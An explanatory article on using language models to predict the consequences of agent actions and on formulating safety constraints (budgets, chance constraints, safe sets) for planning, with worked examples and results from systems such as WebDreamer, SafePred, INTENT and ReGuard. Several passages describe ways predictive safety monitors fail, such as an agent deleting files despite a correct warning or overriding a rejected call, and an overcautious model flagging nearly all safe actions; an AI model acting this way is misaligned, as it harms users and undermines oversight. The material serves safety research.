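# Language models as world models for planning under safety constraints

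## Using a language model to predict what an action will do

A world model predicts the state that follows from a given state and action. An agent with a world model can predict what an action will do before taking it. The idea comes from psychology. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads, and to Edward Tolman, who showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. In machine learning, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber did much to popularise the term in 2018, when they trained agents on experience generated by a learned model of the environment.

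Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to predict what an action will do. A language world model reads the state and the action as text and writes the next state as text. This matters for safety because LLMs now also run agents, which are programs that edit files, place orders and send messages for a user. Such an agent could use a language model to predict the result of each proposed action, then choose the most useful plan whose predicted harm stays within a set limit.

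### The parts, in one example

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free at least 50 gigabytes on the company's file server, whose 500-gigabyte disk is 97% full.

The state is everything about the server and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the files, the running programs, the people who rely on both, and any copies elsewhere. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as running a command that deletes a folder. A transition is one step, made up of the state, the action and the resulting state.

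The agent never sees the whole state. It sees an observation, perhaps a list of folders with their sizes and dates, and nothing in that list need reveal that a folder named "backup_old" holds the only copy of last year's accounts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, starts from this situation, for which the standard name is a partially observable Markov decision process. In a given environment, the next state follows a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action, and the observation follows one that depends on the state:

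$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Papers on language agents often use "state" to mean the text that the model receives, which describes what the agent has observed so far. This imprecision causes problems only when the description omits something important.

Two numbers then describe how good an outcome is. Reward measures progress on the task, here the gigabytes freed. Cost measures harm, such as lost records or a service that stops working, and the scheme keeps it separate from reward. If the agent subtracted cost from reward, a large enough deletion could outweigh the loss of a backup. A safety constraint prevents this by limiting cost regardless of reward, and the limit can take several forms. The planner generates or searches over possible actions and picks among them.

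### From a description to a decision

The agent begins by writing the state down: 15 gigabytes free; a folder "backup_old" of 180 gigabytes, untouched for eleven months; 70 gigabytes of server logs; an 8-gigabyte cache of installation files; an archive server within reach, with plenty of room. The planner, which may be another call to the same LLM, proposes some candidate actions. For each candidate the language model receives the description and the action, together with an instruction to describe what will have changed. A further step reads a cost from each predicted state. With illustrative numbers, the planner might end up with this:

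| Candidate action | Predicted next state | Reward (GB freed) | Cost (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "backup_old" | Last year's accounts are gone, and no other copy exists | 180 | 9 |
| Delete all server logs | Nobody can trace who opened which file this year | 70 | 6 |
| Move logs older than a month to the archive server | Old logs stay readable, but searching them takes longer | 60 | 1 |
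| Clear the installation cache | The next software update downloads its files again | 8 | 0 |

With a cost limit of 2, the planner drops the two deletions at the top and moves the old logs. Without the limit it deletes the backups, which free the most space. In symbols, with $A_t$ for the candidates, $\hat{s}_a$ for the state that the model predicts after action $a$, $r$ for reward, $c$ for cost and $d$ for the limit, the choice is

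$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} \; r(\hat{s}_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\hat{s}_a) \le d$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from predicted text. If the top row had read "an outdated copy of files that also exist elsewhere", its cost would have been near zero and the planner would have run the command.

Systems differ in how they evaluate predicted outcomes. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built a game-playing agent whose LLM predicts both the next state and the reward in prose. The agent looks one step ahead for every available action and takes the one with the most favourable predicted outcome. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) have the model list the safety policies that the predicted outcome would violate. A fixed rule converts that list into a risk score, and the system rejects candidate actions that score above a threshold. *SafePred* separates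 predicting an outcome from judging it because a description of a state doesn't establish whether that state is harmful. For example, a prediction that the logs will be gone describes a harm only when combined with a rule that the company must be able to audit access to its files.

A world model may also have to predict whether an action is possible at all. In *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one LLM (trained it further on specialised examples) to list what must be true before an action can happen, and another to list what the action changes. They used cooking as the test domain. On the file server, the precondition for copying the logs is that the archive server has room, and the effect is that a second copy exists.

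Most real plans need several actions, and for these the planner uses a rollout, a chain of predicted transitions in which each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. For example, moving the logs takes three commands, to compress them, copy them across, and delete the originals. The model predicts the state after compression, uses that state to predict the result of copying, and uses that result to predict the effect of deletion. Costs add up along the chain, and so do errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the copy is complete, deleting the originals appears to have no cost. Many planners therefore execute only the first action of the best rollout, observe the actual result, and plan again from there. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

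### Three things it is easy to confuse with this

An LLM that reads the manager's request and answers with a command implements a policy, a mapping from the task and the history so far to an action. According to Zhu, a policy predicts the action to take in a context, whereas a forward dynamics model, the kind of world model discussed here, predicts what follows from an action. The same LLM can do both under different prompts. A policy on its own may well choose the right command, but it doesn't predict an outcome from which a cost could be determined.

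One can also show an LLM the situation and the command and ask only how risky the command is. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,939 actions on 193 websites, and trained annotators labelled each action as safe, low-risk or high-risk. They prompted off-the-shelf models to describe the page, reason about the likely outcome, and then give a label. Their fine-tuned models gave only the label, because the training data contained no written reasoning. A guard that gives only a label judges an action without stating a predicted result that one could later compare with what happened.

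A model can predict something about an action's consequences without describing the next state. For example, *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard by reinforcement learning (trial and error) in simulated driving and shopping. Given a situation and an action, the guard outputs a number estimating how close the agent will come to failure, even if the agent then acts as safely as it can.

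A simulator is a program that computes the next state by explicit rules. A ten-line script could calculate the free space after deleting a set of files more reliably than any LLM, and its author could check every line. But it would have no information about an accountant who needs the deleted folder in March unless someone had added it. The two approaches can be combined. For video games, *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses one executable transition program in place of free-form language predictions, so that its look-ahead can be compared pixel by pixel with the real game.

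### From block puzzles to web pages to safety

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) developed the first influential form of this approach, Reasoning via Planning, in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. They argued that LLMs of the time wrote plans as a bare sequence of actions, without tracking the state of the world between them. They therefore gave a single LLM two prompts, one to act as an agent that proposes actions in a state and one to act as a world model that describes the state after a given action.

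On Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges up to five blocks into required stacks, a state is a description of where the blocks are and an action is a move such as "pick up the orange block". The reward combines the probability that the LLM assigns to the move with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. A standard algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, then explores a tree of predicted states. It walks down from the root to a promising leaf, adds new candidate moves there, plays the situation forward in prediction to an end, and passes the resulting rewards back up the path. At each branching it picks the action that maximises

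$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated future reward of the action, $N$ counts how often the search has visited a node, $c(s,a)$ is the node the action leads to, and $w$ sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried.

With LLaMA-33B and 20 rounds of search, the method solved all the puzzles that need two moves, 88% of those that need four and 42% of those that need six. The same model solved 17%, 2% and none of them when it reasoned step by step without a world model. Over the whole set of puzzles, LLaMA-33B with search also did about a third better than GPT-4, a larger model, without search. However, all the benchmarks were reasoning tasks (the others were school mathematics and formal logic) in which a wrong move harms nobody, and the method used a reward but no safety constraint.

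*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Ohio State University and Orby AI, applied this idea to real websites with a system called WebDreamer. Safety was part of the motive, because a search that explores by clicking has to be able to go back, and an agent on a shopping site cannot undo every submitted order or changed privacy setting. WebDreamer therefore simulates actions in text before choosing one to execute. At each step it samples candidate actions and asks an LLM to remove the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, the world model generates a short description of what would change on the page. A scoring prompt rates the predicted result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages these scores over several simulations and executes the action with the highest average.

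With GPT-4o as the world model, WebDreamer completed 23.6% of tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted test sites, compared with 17.6% for the same kind of agent without look-ahead. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, WebDreamer completed 37% and the agent without look-ahead 26%. Tree search with real clicks did slightly better than WebDreamer on the test sites, at 26.2%, but only because the experimenters could reset the sites after each failed attempt. It was also much slower, taking about 786 seconds on a shopping task compared with 179 for WebDreamer.

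In one ablation, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scoring model rate the candidate actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this version did slightly better than the plain agent but much worse than the full system, so writing out the predicted consequence of each action helped beyond scoring alone. Predicting one step ahead gave the best results, partly because in longer rollouts the LLM proposed actions that were not available on the predicted page.

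WebDreamer discusses irreversible actions, but its score measures only progress on the task. Research turned to safety in 2025 because LLMs were being used to take actions as well as produce text. According to *DreamGuard* (2026), safety filters for chatbots classify text, but a filter for actions has to deal with what those actions do. *WebGuard*, from a group that overlaps with WebDreamer's, appeared in July. *ProbGuard* (2025) followed in August and modeled the agent and its surroundings as one system that moves between states with certain probabilities, so that a monitor could act before something went wrong. In October, Pandya and colleagues argued that agent safety is fundamentally a sequential decision problem and that failure should be defined by outcomes. For example, a shopping assistant fails when the user's bank balance drops below the cost of living, even if its messages looked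 harmless. They called their guards predictive guardrails, a term that now covers any check that blocks or revises a proposed action based on its predicted consequences.

*SafePred* brought the language world model into this line of work in February 2026. Chen and colleagues observed that earlier work on such models had concentrated on task performance, and they gave an example of harm that a check of the current step alone would miss. An agent setting up a software project changes the version of Python installed on the whole machine. The project now runs, and the step looks like a harmless upgrade, but system services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system. Several more systems based on the same principle appeared within the year. The constraint need not concern harm in the ordinary sense. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large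 Language Models* (2026) uses a language world model to look ahead along a single rollout and keep an agent's spending on paid tools under a hard limit.

### Why people hope it will work

The main reason to use LLMs to predict what an action will do is the amount of text they have been trained on. Xie and colleagues point out that people write about a world with stable regularities, in which brakes stop bicycles and hot water boils, so text about actions is full of their consequences. They add that a plausible answer doesn't prove understanding, and that answers get worse in situations far from the training text. Zhu makes the same point about training, because when an LLM learns to continue an account of somebody doing something, the next words often describe the result. System administrators have written about their disasters online for decades, so an LLM trained on those accounts has many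 examples to draw on when predicting what will happen if a command deletes a directory. Whether this amounts to having a world model is contested. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Yann LeCun, a leading machine learning researcher, for the view that LLMs of the present type lack one in principle. But the scheme only needs good enough predictions about the actions in question.

Using an LLM to predict what an action will do also avoids the need to build a simulator. A chess program can plan because somebody wrote down the rules of chess. No such rules exist for a company's file server together with its staff, auditors and half-forgotten scripts, and the web is even harder to write rules for because it changes all the time. An LLM can work from whatever description the agent can give. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), text also takes far less computation to generate than predicted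 images, and a manager can read the prediction "no other copy exists" and object to it.

An agent can use a language model to predict what a command will do before running it. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that a folder mattered by deleting it. Predicting the result first takes some computing time but doesn't delete the folder.

### What would have to be true

Concluding that an agent will do little harm because the model predicts little harm depends on five premises, any one of which can be false while the other four are true.

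1. The constraint expresses what people want to prevent, and an acceptable action exists. A cost that counts deleted files would pass an agent that overwrites them. And if every way of freeing 50 gigabytes breaks something, the agent needs another option, such as asking the manager. Doing nothing may not qualify, because a server whose disk fills up stops working. Pandya and colleagues give the starker case of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle.

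2. The model predicts the effects of the actions the agent would take. This concerns the particular commands on this particular server. On Linux, for example, deleting a log file that a running program still holds open frees no space until the program closes it. A model that misses this will predict 70 gigabytes where the agent gets none.

3. The model foresees harmful outcomes and recognises them as harmful. The prediction has to mention that the accounts are gone, and whatever reads the cost has to rate that as serious. Most deletions on an office server are harmless, so a model could be right about nearly all of them and still miss the one that matters.

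4. Predictions stay reliable for the plans that search selects. A planner does not sample actions at random; it picks those with the best predicted results. If the model is too optimistic about one command in fifty, a planner that compares fifty commands has a good chance of finding that one and preferring it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists this among the ways in which an error in prediction becomes a danger in the world.

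5. The prediction governs what the agent does. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, distinguish three arrangements. With no prediction, the policy $\pi$ maps the context straight to an action, $a_t = \pi(x_t)$. In the informed arrangement it proposes an action, receives the predicted risk $\hat{r}_t$ and chooses again, $a'_t = \pi(x_t, a_t, \hat{r}_t)$, with full freedom to ignore the warning. In the constrained arrangement a gate $G$ reads the prediction, and its output $b_t = G(\hat{r}_t)$ decides whether the action runs or goes back for revision. An agent on the file server that reads "no other copy exists" and deletes the folder anyway has had the benefit of a correct prediction, and the accounts are still gone.

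## Writing safety as a constraint on plans

However good its predictions are, the agent on the file server needs a rule for which predicted harms to accept. The opening example compared one predicted harm with one limit, but most plans have several possible outcomes. "Keep the harm under the limit" could then refer to the average harm over many runs, the chance that anything goes wrong, or the harm in the worst possible run. Each interpretation is sensible, and they can favour opposite plans.

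An invented example has three plans. Plan A moves old logs to the archive server. It is worth 8 to the company and has a 4% chance of garbling some files, which has a cost of 1 and can be repaired by an administrator from a backup. Plan B deletes a folder that looks like a duplicate. It is worth 10 and has a 0.5% chance of destroying the only copy of last year's accounts, which has a cost of 20 and cannot be undone. Plan C clears the installation cache, which is worth 2 and harms nobody. If these numbers are exactly right, as we assume for now, the expected cost is 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 for plan A, 0.005 × 20 = 0.10 for plan B, and zero for plan C.

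| Rule | Test | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Highest reward minus λ times expected cost | B for λ below about 33, A up to 150, C above that |
| Expected-cost budget | Expected cost at most 0.05 | A |
| Limit on the probability of harm | Chance of any loss at most 1% | B |
| Hard limit | No possible run costs more than 1 | A |
| Safe set | No possible run ends in an irrecoverable loss | A |

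### Penalties and budgets

Penalties and expected-cost budgets both work with two averages. For a policy $\pi$, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, write the expected total reward $J$ and the expected total cost $J_c$ as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

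Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen when the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ are just below 1, so later rewards and costs count for less.

A penalty subtracts weighted expected harm from expected reward, so the agent maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward offsets one unit of harm. Plan B scores $10 - 0.10\lambda$ and plan A scores $8 - 0.04\lambda$, so they tie at $\lambda = 2/0.06 \approx 33$, and the agent picks plan B at any lower weight. A manager who chooses 30 because a unit of harm seems about that bad has therefore authorised plan B's deletion, but would have to do this calculation to notice.

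A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and cost apart and sets a budget $d$ for the cost:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

There can be several costs, each with its own budget. This general version goes back to Altman (1999). *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies it to text generation, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. On the file server, the manager could set one budget for lost data and another for privacy breaches. Staying well within the privacy budget would not allow the agent to lose more data.

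With a budget of 0.05, plan A passes and plan B doesn't, but an agent that may choose at random can still use plan B some of the time. Suppose it takes plan B with probability $q$ and plan A otherwise. The expected cost is $0.04 + 0.06q$, which reaches 0.05 at $q = 1/6$, and the expected value there is $8 + 2/6 \approx 8.33$. This policy is the optimum of the CMDP and beats plan A alone, but it also destroys the accounts in about one run in 1,200.

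### How an algorithm finds the multiplier

A planner with three plans can check each of them against the budget directly. Training a policy is harder, because there are far too many possible policies to list. The usual method turns the constraint back into a penalty and lets an algorithm find the weight. It works on the Lagrangian, a single expression that combines the objective and the constraint:

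$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now called a multiplier. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier for the current policy, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

If the policy exceeds the budget, the multiplier rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the policy stays below the budget, the multiplier falls.

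For example, with the three plans and $\eta = 200$, the multiplier starts at 0 and the agent takes plan B, which is 0.05 over budget, so the multiplier rises by 10. After four such rounds it is 40, above the switching point of 33. The agent now takes plan A, which is 0.01 under budget, and the multiplier falls by 2 per round until it reaches 32. The agent then takes plan B again, and the multiplier rises to 42. From then on, the agent repeats five rounds of plan A and one of plan B. The multiplier never settles, but the agent's choices average out to exactly the optimal mix.

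Real algorithms have the same problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the update is a form of integral control, since it responds to the accumulated error. They report that it oscillates and overshoots, so the agent violates its constraint during training. They reduced the oscillation by making the update also respond to the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats the earlier updates as special cases, though it was tested only in simulation. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods are also sensitive to step size, especially a version in which a neural network sets a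 different multiplier for each state.

Even with a well-tuned multiplier, the agent may act unsafely while it is learning. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this kind of algorithm ensures safety only once it converges. An agent learning on the real file server could delete the folder several times before then.

Learning from predicted costs avoids that damage, but then the multiplier depends on the predictions. If a predictor halved every cost, plan B's predicted cost would be exactly 0.05, the multiplier would stay at 0, and the agent would delete the folder every time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that a neural network's estimates of future cost were biased enough to stop the agent from learning safe policies. The researchers instead adjusted the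 multiplier using the actual cost of each training episode.

Sometimes no fixed penalty selects the best plan within the budget. Suppose there is a fourth plan worth 8.2 at an expected cost of exactly 0.05. If the agent must commit to a single plan, this is the best one within the budget. But it beats plan A on penalised score only if $\lambda$ is below 20, and plan B only if $\lambda$ is above 36, so no penalty ever selects it. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, proves that in some problems every fixed penalty gives either a solution that breaks the constraint or one that gives up performance for more safety than the constraint requires.

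A planner with a world model can also apply the budget directly to its rollouts. Latyshev and colleagues do this for simulated robots with SPOWL, a system that searches for action sequences with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. They object to a fixed cost threshold because it ignores errors in the estimates. SPOWL therefore also trains a cautious policy by a Lagrangian method and, at each decision, sets the threshold to the average predicted cost of that policy's action sequences. A planned sequence must match or beat the policy's average on both reward and cost. If none does, the planner uses the policy's sequences instead. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, although the same world model still predicts reward and cost for both the planned sequences and the policy's.

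### What an average can hide

A budget on expected cost limits probability and severity only in combination. If a disaster has a cost of 20 and the budget is 0.05, a plan can cause the disaster with probability 0.05/20, or 0.25%, and still comply. If an agent runs such a plan on 400 servers, it meets the budget on each one, but the expected number of disasters is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

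One response is to assign the disaster a higher cost, but the scheme's safety then depends on a number that somebody had to make up. At a cost of 2,000, the same budget allows the disaster only once in 40,000 runs. A cost of 20 implies that losing the accounts is as bad as garbling some log files 20 times, and few managers would accept that comparison if it were stated explicitly.

Discounting can also bring a plan that risks disaster within the budget. Suppose the cost of plan B arises when the accountant looks for the missing folder, 100 steps after the deletion, and $\gamma_c$ is 0.99, a common choice. The cost of 20 shrinks to about 7.3 and the expected cost of plan B to 0.037, which is within the budget of 0.05. A designer can prevent this by assigning the cost at the moment of deletion, but the world model must then predict at that moment what effect the deletion will have in March.

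### Limits on probability and on every run

A chance constraint limits the probability of harm directly. In the form that *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold $\eta$ must stay below $\epsilon$:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_t C(s_t,a_t) > \eta\Big] < \epsilon$$

With $\eta = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, this rule rejects plan A, which garbles files 4% of the time, and accepts plan B. It limits the probability of a loss regardless of the loss's size. A second limit, such as at most a 0.1% chance of a loss with cost above 1, would fix this example, but the manager has to think of it, and every degree of severity that matters needs its own limit.

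Chance constraints and cumulative budgets are related. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose the cost so that a budget implies a limit $\delta$ on the probability of harm. Over $T+1$ time steps, the agent incurs a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ for each step in an unsafe state and earns a credit of $\delta/(T+1)$ for each step in a safe one. Without discounting, a run with $N$ unsafe steps has a total cost of $N - \delta$. If the expected total is at most zero, then

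$$\Pr[N \ge 1] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \delta$$

because every run in which anything goes wrong has at least one unsafe step. With discounting, the probability of harm can exceed $\delta$ by a small amount that shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1, and a stricter budget removes the excess.

The converse does not hold. If plan B's loss left the system unsafe for 20 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps would be 0.1 and the plan would exceed the budget for $\delta = 1\%$, even though its chance of causing harm is only 0.5%. The stricter test is better here because it accounts for how long the harm lasts.

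A hard limit allows no exceptions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a requirement that the total cost stays within a threshold $\xi$ with probability 1:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^h\, c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\Big] = 1$$

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists this with two other constraints that must hold with certainty, one on the states an agent may enter and one on the cost of each step. On the file server, a hard cumulative limit could cap the total hours of downtime, a state constraint could require that a copy of the accounts always exists, and a limit on each step could forbid any command that deletes more than 10 gigabytes. *SafePred* also applies its risk threshold to each proposed step.

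Almost every useful action has some chance of going wrong, so a hard limit of $\xi = 0$ would rule out almost all of them. In the example, it leaves only plan C. Setting $\xi = 1$ also allows plan A, whose worst-case cost is exactly 1, so the manager can tolerate garbled files while still banning irrecoverable losses. This guarantee holds because the example lists every possible outcome. A real planner has only the outcomes that its world model produces, so "with probability 1" means only that no forecast contained the harm.

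Estimating small probabilities from forecasts also takes many samples. Suppose a planner samples rollouts from a language world model to check that a plan's chance of harm is below 1%. For 95% confidence, it needs 299 consecutive rollouts without harm. Doubt about the model's accuracy adds further uncertainty.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes explicit constraints from implicit ones. An explicit constraint, such as a cap on an electric car's energy use before the next charging station, has a formula that a program can evaluate. An implicit constraint has no such formula, so the system has to learn a function that checks it. A limit on the size of a deletion is explicit, but a rule that the deletion must not hurt anyone is implicit, so an agent would consult a language model to check that rule.

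### Safe sets

Budgets and limits add up what goes wrong, whereas a safe set contains every state from which the agent has some course of action that avoids failure indefinitely. Defining the set requires first specifying the failures, which are the states that nobody is prepared to accept.

A system can therefore leave the safe set before any harm occurs. Suppose the file server has 15 gigabytes free and its logs grow by 5 gigabytes a day, so the space will run out in three days. If the only available remedy takes four days, the server is already outside the safe set, although everything still works and a check of the current state would show no problem. A system can also stay in the set after a recoverable loss. If the logs are garbled, somebody loses an afternoon, but the backup remains and the agent can still keep the accounts safe.

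The term "safe set" also has a weaker meaning. Chen, As and Krause learn a safe set from texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It is a region in the space of a language model's internal activations, bounded by flat surfaces that each represent one constraint. When the activations leave the region, their method moves them back with the smallest change it can find. Membership in the region depends on the text so far, not on whether the model can avoid failure from there on.

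Whether a state lies in the safe set can depend on details that the task does not need. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. For example, if the task is to free disk space, deleting a 180-gigabyte folder earns the same reward whether or not a second copy exists, but whether the deletion is safe depends on that copy. Training a world model only to predict progress therefore does not require it to track whether the copy exists.

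### A hard limit on spending

Overspending is one of the easiest harms to constrain, because prices are numbers that an agent can look up in advance. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (February 2026) studies an agent that answers questions by calling paid online tools, such as a service that supplies a company's accounts. The budget is a hard limit on every run, so the agent earns no reward if its total spending exceeds the budget, however good its answer is.

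The simpler of its two designs, the Monte Carlo Oracle, runs one rollout before each purchase. The agent proposes a tool call, and a language model with 3 billion parameters writes what the tool might return. This model was trained on about 100,000 records of real tool calls. The agent reads the simulated reply and proposes its next call, and the two continue until the agent gives its final answer. The oracle then adds up the prices along the rollout. If the total fits the remaining budget, the first call goes ahead. Otherwise, the oracle blocks it and shows the agent the sequence of calls that would have overspent.

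A single rollout can be lucky. A search tool may return something useful in the rollout and nonsense in reality, after which the agent pays to try again. The second design, INTENT, therefore splits the forecast in two. One model estimates the probability $\rho$ that a call will give the agent what it wants, and another writes a reply on the assumption that it does. This produces a plan in which everything works, and INTENT then corrects its price for failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability $\rho$ and the agent keeps trying until one does, the expected number of attempts is $1/\rho$, so a call with price $p$ has an expected cost of $p/\rho$. The oracle lets the call go ahead if the agent can pay for it now and if

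$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{p_k}{\rho_k} \;\le\; B_t$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget. In this formula $\gamma$ expresses an attitude to risk and has nothing to do with discounting. The experiments set it to 0.5, which makes the check more lenient than the estimate alone would suggest.

One task was to get Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios on a budget of 50 credits. An agent that knew all the prices bought the cash flow for 38 credits, noted that 12 remained, and then spent 23 on the balance sheet, going 11 over budget. INTENT blocked the same first purchase. It estimated that the 38-credit tool had a 35% chance of success, which made the expected cost about 109 credits, and added about 11 for an income statement. Half of that total, about 60, exceeded the budget. INTENT also blocked the agent's next proposal, a tool that cost only 7 credits but had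 a 2% chance of success. The third proposal cost 9 credits and worked. INTENT then approved two more purchases, which brought the total spent to 43 credits.

The main test used 765 tasks with randomly assigned prices. When GPT-4.1 mini was the agent and was told the prices, it stayed within budget in 67% of tasks and solved 31% within budget. With INTENT, it never overspent and solved 64%. INTENT also raised the success rate of GPT-5 nano, a model that reasons before it answers, from 49% to 76%. GPT-4.1 mini also judged whether the answers were good enough, so in the first comparison it was judging its own answers.

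The perfect compliance owes little to the language world model, however. Three competing methods also stayed within budget every time, because each blocked any call that the agent could not afford. This check only compares a call's price with the remaining budget, but it keeps total spending within the budget whatever the model forecasts. INTENT even lets the agent override the forecast by repeating a call that the oracle has just rejected. The oracle then accepts the call without another rollout, provided that the agent can afford it.

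Look-ahead helped the agent spend its money well. With GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT solved 64% of the tasks, while the best competing method solved 53%. When the researchers removed the rollout and checked only the next call, INTENT's success rate fell to 60%. Replacing the model that estimates $\rho$ with a simple table of each tool's past success rate lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point.

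Spending is an easy case for two reasons. First, the agent knows the price of a call before making it, whereas the harm from deleting a folder may become clear only when somebody needs the folder. Second, an agent that runs short of credits can stop buying and answer with what it has. Since stopping uses no credits, every state within the budget belongs to the safe set.

### When refusing to act is unsafe

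A moving car is different, because an agent that does nothing carries on in the direction it was going. Pandya and colleagues built their guardrail, ReGuard, for situations like this, and they start from the safe set. A margin function $\ell(s)$ gives the distance to failure in state $s$, for example the metres between the car and the nearest obstacle, and is negative in a state of failure. In place of $s$ itself, the guardrail works with $z$, a representation of what the agent has observed and done so far. The safety value of a starting point is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent tries as hard as it can to stay safe:

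$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t), \qquad \text{safe set} = \{z_0 : V(z_0) \ge 0\}$$

A CMDP adds costs up, whereas this formula keeps only the worst moment. An hour of careful driving does nothing to offset a collision.

In one of the test settings, the car moves at a constant 10 metres per second and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. If a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres is straight ahead and the car is 8 metres from its edge, the margin is 8 metres, but the safety value is about −0.4 and the car will hit the obstacle whatever the driver does. This is because the centre of the tightest turn is $\sqrt{18^2 + 12^2} \approx 21.6$ metres from the centre of the obstacle, and the car needs 22 metres to clear it. At 15 metres from the edge, a hard turn still clears the obstacle by almost 6 metres, but an agent that refuses to give a steering command there hits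 it a second and a half later.

To judge a single action $a$, the guardrail uses a recursive form of the same idea, in which a plus sign marks the situation after the action:

$$Q(z,a) = \min\big\{\ell(s_+),\; \mathbb{E}[V(z_+)]\big\}, \qquad V(z) = \max_a Q(z,a)$$

The guardrail uses $Q$ both to monitor the agent's actions and to choose the fallback. If the agent's proposed action has a positive $Q$, it goes ahead unchanged. If not, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest $Q$. The agent can therefore act freely until the last moment at which the fallback can still keep it safe.

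Because this formula averages safety values, it has the problem described earlier of approving actions with a small chance of a very unsafe outcome. Suppose an action leads to a safety value of +1 with probability 99.5% and of −20 with probability 0.5%. The average is about 0.9, so the monitor approves the action. The car in the driving tests moves deterministically, so chance in its motion cannot cause this problem. For unpredictable surroundings, or when the agent cannot tell which of several states it is in, Pandya and colleagues point to a stricter version that requires every state consistent with the agent's information to be safe. On the file server, the agent would then have to treat "backup_old" as the only copy until it had checked.

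ReGuard is a language model with 1 billion parameters that outputs $Q$, and it learned from the actual margin that a simulator reported after every action. No language model writes out a prediction of what will happen next. The design therefore shows what a constraint on consequences can do when the training outcomes are reliable, but leaves open whether a language model's forecasts could replace those outcomes.

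In the driving test, the car has to pass two obstacles and reach the far end of a track. Steering on its own, ReGuard reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A reference guardrail with access to the exact positions reached the goal in 85%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached it in 40%, although current models might do better. A steering model trained on another language model's verdicts about whether each action would keep the car safe reached the goal in 44% of runs. The same kind of training with correct verdicts from the reference guardrail raised this to 82%. Most of the shortfall seems to occur because language models predict poorly where a steering command will take the car.

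ReGuard's monitor has a serious weakness in its risk recall, the share of dangerous cases that a predictor flags as dangerous. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but it flagged only 56% of those from which the fallback went on to fail, because it overestimated the fallback's ability to rescue the car. GPT-5 was too cautious, flagging 92% of the dangerous actions but also 98% of the safe ones.

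The shopping test gives the agent a basket that costs too much and a limited number of steps to bring it under 50 dollars before checkout. In one case it could remove only five items, so a wrong choice early left too much in the basket at the end. ReGuard succeeded in seven of eight starting situations, and so did GPT-4o without special training, but eight cases are too few to rank the two.

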